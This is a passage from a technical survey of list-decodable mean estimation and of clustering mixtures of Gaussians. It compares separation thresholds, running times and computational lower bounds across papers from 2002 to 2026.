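Because Gaussian tails are thin, the 2018 multifilter can protect nearly all the inliers with a modest overlap between its two subsets. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020), by Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard, adapts the method to inliers with bounded covariance, which may have heavy tails. Its algorithm lowers the weight of suspicious points in proportion to their squared distance from the central interval. This trimming removes a fraction of the inliers' weight that is at least 24 log₂(2/α) times smaller than the fraction removed from the whole dataset, or about 100 times smaller when α is 0.1. Splits follow a similar rule. If the overlap extends a distance R on each side of the threshold, each subset must leave out at least a fraction 48 log₂(2/α)/R² of the total weight, while Chebyshev's inequality limits the inliers' loss to about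 1/R².

The error is of order σ log(1/α)/√α, where σ² bounds the variance, and this is within a logarithmic factor of optimal. Each round needs only one leading eigenvector, and the total running time is about |T|²n/α² up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions with α = 0.1, that is around 10¹⁰ operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The basic list has order 1/α² entries, and a quick final step cuts this to order 1/α.

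For Gaussian inliers, the 2018 paper predicted that a modified algorithm could reach the optimal error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* reports that a 2022 algorithm does so. The algorithm returns on the order of 1/α candidates with an error of order √log(1/α), but it still needs a quasi-polynomial number of points, n^O(log(1/α)).

Distributions with q bounded moments but no other known structure fall between these two cases. For these, Hopkins and Tiegel obtain an error of order n^(1/4−1/(2q))/α^(2/q) in polynomial time. With q = 8, n = 100 and α = 10⁻⁴, this is about 24, compared with 100 for variance-based methods and about 3 for the minimax error, ignoring constants. The bound grows with the dimension, so it improves on the variance-based methods only when inliers are rare enough, which for q = 8 means α below about n^(−3/4).

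Linear regression with a corrupted majority is harder still. Each genuine point is a pair (x, y) in which y equals β·x plus noise, and the list should contain a candidate close to β. The first algorithms took time n^poly(1/α), and lower bounds for SQ algorithms and low-degree polynomials suggest that this running time may be unavoidable. In *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025), Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues study an easier version in which the data arrives in batches and a fraction α of the batches are entirely genuine. A batch might be all of one user's ratings on a film recommendation site.

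Their algorithm averages the product yx within each batch. Under their assumptions, this average has mean β for a genuine batch, so a list-decodable mean estimator can produce candidates for β. The algorithm then subtracts each candidate's predictions from the y values and repeats the process on the remainders. Each round at least halves the error of the best candidate. The algorithm prunes the list after every round because it would otherwise grow by a factor of about 1/α each time.

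Halving the error requires large enough batches. An estimator based on variances needs more than about 1/α points per batch, as did an earlier algorithm from 2023. Diakonikolas and colleagues use higher moments to reduce this to order k²α^(−6/k). A larger k means higher moments and a longer running time. With α at 10⁻⁶ and k = 12, the formula gives about 144,000 points instead of a million. At α = 0.01 it gives no saving for any k. The researchers also give evidence that the data and running time their algorithm uses would not be enough for batches much smaller than log(1/α).

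## From a list of means to a mixture of Gaussians

Any component of a mixture can count as the genuine data, with all the others as outliers. If α is the share of the smallest component, a list-decodable estimator therefore has to return a candidate near every component's mean. Charikar and colleagues used this observation to cluster mixtures. Diakonikolas and colleagues used it to learn mixtures of spherical Gaussians, which means estimating every component's mean, variance and share of the points. The difficulty depends on how far apart the means are. If they can be arbitrarily close, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of components k.

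### From candidates to clusters

The simplest case is a mixture in which every component has variance 1 in every direction. The algorithm starts by reducing the dimension. Two means lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and k means lie in a flat subspace of at most k − 1 dimensions. The data has variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to that subspace, and the distances between the means add variance inside it. The algorithm therefore finds the k − 1 directions of largest variance and projects the points onto the subspace they span. Ten clusters in 10,000 dimensions become ten clusters in 9 dimensions, still Gaussian and almost as far apart. With d = 2, the list-decoder then evaluates about 80 polynomials instead of about 100 million.

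The list-decoder returns on the order of 1/α candidate means. Several may be close to the same true mean, and some may not be close to any. The algorithm draws a fresh set of points and assigns each one to its nearest candidate.

For example, suppose two means are 10 standard deviations apart and the list's error is 1. The list then has a candidate within 1 standard deviation of the first mean, while a candidate for the second mean is at least 9 away from the first. A point from the first cluster is assigned wrongly only if it falls beyond the midpoint between these candidates, which is at least 4 standard deviations from the first mean. The chance of that is at most about 3 in 100,000.

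Candidates far from every mean receive few points for the same reason. The algorithm drops any candidate that, together with its close neighbours, receives less than 2α/3 of the points. It then groups the remaining candidates that are within a third of the required separation of each other, leaving one group per component. The points assigned to a group form a cluster, and the cluster's size gives the component's share. Nearly all the points in each cluster are now genuine, so the filter from the 2016 work can estimate the component's mean.

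The method fails if the list's error is too large compared with the separation between the means. If the error could be 5 when the means are 10 apart, a single candidate halfway between them would satisfy the guarantee for both, and the algorithm would merge the two clusters. The proof requires a separation of at least 100 times the error plus a term of order √log(k/δ), where δ is the desired accuracy. The added term keeps the overlap between the clusters' tails small.

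### How far apart the means must be

For 15 years, the best efficient algorithm for spherical Gaussians was the one Santosh Vempala and Grant Wang published in 2002. It reduces the data to about k dimensions and then groups points by pairwise distance. Hopkins and Li (2017), in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs*, explain why this approach fails below a separation of about k^(1/4). With k = 10⁶, the squared distance between two points from the same cluster is about 2,000,000, give or take 2,800. If the points come from different clusters whose means are Δ apart, the squared distance is larger by about Δ². This increase is detectable only if Δ² is larger than the random variation, which is of order √k.

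Assigning points to candidates avoids this noise, because only a point's position along the line between two candidates matters. Along any line, a cluster has a standard deviation of 1, whatever the dimension. The required separation then depends mainly on the list's error, which is about k^(1/(2d)) for k equal components. For any fixed ε > 0, choosing d = 1/(2ε) reduces it to about k^ε.

Regev and Vijayaraghavan (2017) proved in *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* that, for equal components, the smallest separation any method can handle with a polynomial number of samples is of order √log k. A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Even if we know all the means, the chance that a point falls closer to one particular wrong mean is about exp(−Δ²/8). There are k − 1 wrong means, so Δ² must grow like log k to keep the total chance of error small.

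Their proof that smaller separations are not enough uses a pigeonhole argument. In about log k dimensions, there are so many ways to place k means that two quite different arrangements must have nearly the same moments up to a high order. The two mixtures then produce almost identical data, so telling them apart takes more than polynomially many samples.

The table compares the separations for k equal components. It gives only the leading terms, without constants or smaller logarithmic factors.

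| Method | Components | Separation | When k = 10⁶ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Any with bounded covariance | √k | 1,000 | Polynomial |
| Vempala and Wang | Spherical Gaussians | k^(1/4) | 31.6 | Polynomial |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, fixed ε | Spherical Gaussians | k^ε | 4.0 for ε = 0.1 | Polynomial in n, 1/δ and (k/ε)^(1/ε) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, d of order log k | Spherical Gaussians | log^(3/2) k | 51 | Polynomial in n, 1/δ and k^(log k) |
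| Regev and Vijayaraghavan | Spherical Gaussians | √log k | 3.7 | Exponential in k |

Even on leading terms alone, the log^(3/2) k result improves on k^(1/4) only above about 24 million components. With the omitted factors included, the 2018 expression exceeds 1,000 for a million components, as the list's error did at α = 10⁻⁶. Vempala and Wang's full expression, as Regev and Vijayaraghavan state it, is about 160 in a million dimensions with δ = 0.01. So the 2018 theorem doesn't show that the new algorithm would do better than the old one on a dataset of realistic size.

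Regev and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm is slow only because of its first stage, which finds rough estimates of the means. Its second stage takes estimates within a small multiple of √log k of the true means and quickly refines them to any accuracy. It divides space into the regions nearest to each estimate, then solves a system of equations that relates the average of the points in each region to the true means. A fast way to find the rough estimates would therefore give a fast algorithm at the minimum separation.

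### Unequal variances and bad data

The list-decoder needs the variance of the inliers. If the components have different, unknown variances, the algorithm can estimate them from the distances between points, which are very predictable in high dimensions. For example, two points from a component with standard deviation 3 in n = 10,000 dimensions are about 424 apart. If a tighter component with standard deviation 1 has its mean nearby, the nearest neighbour of a point from the wide component may come from the tight one, at a distance of about 316. Dividing these distances by √n gives 4.24 and 3.16. In general, the scaled distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is between σ and √2σ, up to a small error, where σ is the standard deviation of the point's own component.

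A constant-factor estimate is too rough for the list-decoder, so the algorithm tries a grid of possible variances spaced by a factor of 1 + 1/(10n). For the grid value just below the true variance, at least 90% of the component behaves like a Gaussian with exactly that variance, and the rest counts as outliers. Running the list-decoder once for each value gives a longer list, but its length is still polynomial in n/α.

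Merging candidates is harder when clusters differ in width, because a distance that is small for a wide cluster can be large for a narrow one. Without a further check, the algorithm could mistake several tight clusters for one wide cluster. It therefore finds the radius around each point that contains an α/2 share of the data, and uses this radius to estimate the spread of the point's component. It keeps a candidate only if enough of the points assigned to it or its neighbours have an estimated spread that matches the variance used to find the candidate. The required separation between the means of two components then scales with the sum of the components' standard deviations.

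Both versions tolerate a small fraction of arbitrary outliers. With equal variances, this fraction must be less than a quarter of the smallest component's share, so with ten equally sized clusters, just under 2.5% of the data can be bad. Some such limit is unavoidable, since outliers as numerous as the smallest cluster could form a convincing fake cluster.

### Sum-of-squares methods

Two other papers at the same 2018 conference reached similar separations using sum-of-squares proofs. Such a proof shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 4xy + 5y² equals (x − 2y)² + y², so it can't be negative. Some non-negative polynomials can't be written this way, but when a low-degree proof exists, a computer can find it with a semidefinite program.

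These methods rely on the fact that, if the separation is at least k^γ, any large enough group of points whose moments up to order about 1/γ look Gaussian in every direction must consist almost entirely of one true cluster. Checking every possible group would take exponential time, and even checking the high moments of one group in every direction is a hard problem. The two papers instead describe the group by polynomial equations, require a sum-of-squares proof that its moments are bounded, and solve a relaxed version of the equations. The relaxation is good enough because the fact about clusters can be proved using only simple inequalities, such as Hölder's, which also have sum-of-squares proofs.

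Hopkins and Li handle a separation of k^γ in time (nk)^O(1/γ²). They also reach the minimum separation, up to a constant factor, with n^O(log k) samples and n^O(log² k) time. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and his co-authors also runs in quasi-polynomial time but needs a larger separation, log^(3/2) k. They noted that a list-decoder with optimal error would close this gap.

Kothari, Steinhardt and Steurer (2018), in *Robust Moment Estimation and Improved Clustering via Sum of Squares*, reach separation k^γ in time n^O(1/γ) for a much wider class of components, the Poincaré distributions, for which the variance of any smooth function is at most a constant times its average squared gradient. These include Gaussians and many other distributions, some with heavier tails. *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms* (Kothari and Steinhardt, 2017), an earlier version of half of this work,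 shows that the method tolerates outliers up to an eighth of the smallest cluster. If there are more outliers or the clusters are too close together, it can still return a list of order 1/α candidate means. Steurer and Tiegel (2021), in *SoS Degree Reduction with Applications to Clustering and Robust Moment Estimation*, later made sum-of-squares clustering significantly faster with the same guarantees.

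For several years, researchers did not know whether these methods work for all subgaussian components. The methods need a sum-of-squares proof that the moments are bounded, and many researchers suspected that some subgaussian distributions have none. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, proved that every subgaussian distribution has such a proof. They showed that the proofs exist without constructing them, using a theorem by Michel Talagrand that bounds the largest value of a family of linear functions of subgaussian data by the corresponding value for Gaussian data. Polynomial-time algorithms can therefore cluster mixtures of arbitrary subgaussian distributions at separation k^γ for any fixed γ > 0.

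### Close to the minimum separation in polynomial time

All three approaches from 2018 take quasi-polynomial time once the separation is only a power of log k, because they need moments of ever higher order, and writing down the moments of order t takes about n^t numbers. Li and Liu (2021), in *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time*, use high moments without writing them down. For any fixed c > 0, their algorithm clusters spherical Gaussians with equal variances in polynomial time at a separation of order (log k)^(1/2+c). With k = 10⁶ and c = 0.1, the leading term is 4.8, compared with the minimum of 3.7.

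The algorithm uses the scaled difference (x − x′)/√2 to decide whether two points x and x′ belong together. If both come from the same cluster, this is a sample from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Otherwise, the mean is at least Δ/√2 from the origin. Taking high powers widens the gap between these two cases.

The relevant information about the moments lies in a subspace of fewer than k² dimensions. The differences have fewer than k² possible non-zero means, and the tth powers of these means, viewed as vectors with n^t entries, span the subspace. Li and Liu find it one order at a time. They combine the compressed moments of order t − 1 with one more copy of the n coordinates, then use an eigenvalue computation to compress the result again. They also replace the usual Hermite polynomials with random ones that have the same average and are sums of simple products,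 so the algorithm can apply the chain of compressions to each factor in turn. The final compressed values are much smaller for pairs from the same cluster than for pairs from different clusters.

This result suggests that reducing the problem to list-decoding discards useful information. The SQ lower bound for list-decoding is evidence that achieving an error of only a power of log(1/α) takes more than polynomial time when the outliers are arbitrary. Li and Liu avoid this obstacle because the other points in their problem also come from Gaussians with the same known variance, which their algorithm uses when it averages over the whole dataset. The list-decoding approach assumes less but needs a larger separation for the same running time.

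Knowing the shape of the components seems essential. According to Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension*, if the covariance is unknown and only assumed to be bounded, any SQ algorithm needs complexity of order n^Ω(1/γ) at separation k^γ. Polynomial-time SQ algorithms therefore cannot succeed at a separation of a power of log k when k grows polynomially with the dimension.

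Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach √log k itself, up to a constant, still appears to be open. In *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (November 2026), Carpentier and Verzelen still describe Li and Liu's algorithm as nearly matching the minimum, and mention no polynomial-time method that reaches it. They also note that the number of samples Li and Liu's algorithm needs is a power of nk whose exponent grows in proportion to 1/c.

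Smaller separations are possible if we accept a worse dependence on k. *Pair Correlation Factor and the Sample Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) makes no assumption about separation. It reports that when the means are more than 1 apart, about 1/δ² samples are enough for accuracy δ. This is consistent with Regev and Vijayaraghavan's lower bound, which concerns how the number of samples grows with k.

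### When samples are limited

Recent work studies how many samples a fast algorithm needs, and most of the evidence comes from low-degree polynomials of the whole dataset. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) finds that, with few samples relative to the dimension, these polynomials fail when Δ² is below the smaller of √n and √(nk²/|T|), up to logarithmic factors. For 100,000 points from 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the threshold for efficient methods is a separation of about 5.6, while a method with unlimited time needs about 2.6.

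The problem changes when there are many more clusters than dimensions, because the clusters can then be arranged so that simple statistics don't show where they are. Suppose there are two clusters on each coordinate axis, at equal distances on either side of the origin. The variance of the data is the same in every direction, so principal directions don't help locate the clusters. In their October 2026 paper, Carpentier and Verzelen use error-correcting codes to construct harder examples. With about n² clusters, the moments up to order five can match those of random signs. For these examples, low-degree polynomials need at least about k²n^(3/2) samples when the separation is only a power of log k.

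Their November paper considers centres placed at random. If k = n^(p/2) with p > 2, and the separation grows more slowly than any power of k, low-degree polynomials need about k²n^(⌈p⌉/2) samples, where ⌈p⌉ is p rounded up. That many samples are also enough when p is not an integer. For 316 clusters in 100 dimensions, this is about 100 million samples, whereas about 5,500 would be enough with unlimited computing time, again ignoring constants and smaller factors.

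These bounds are strong evidence that fast algorithms can't achieve everything that slower ones can, but they do not prove that every fast algorithm fails. A conjecture would have extended such bounds to all polynomial-time algorithms for a broad class of testing problems, but its standard form turned out to be false. Carpentier and Verzelen still consider the failure of low-degree polynomials one of the most convincing signs of a computational barrier, because these polynomials match the best known fast algorithms on many problems.
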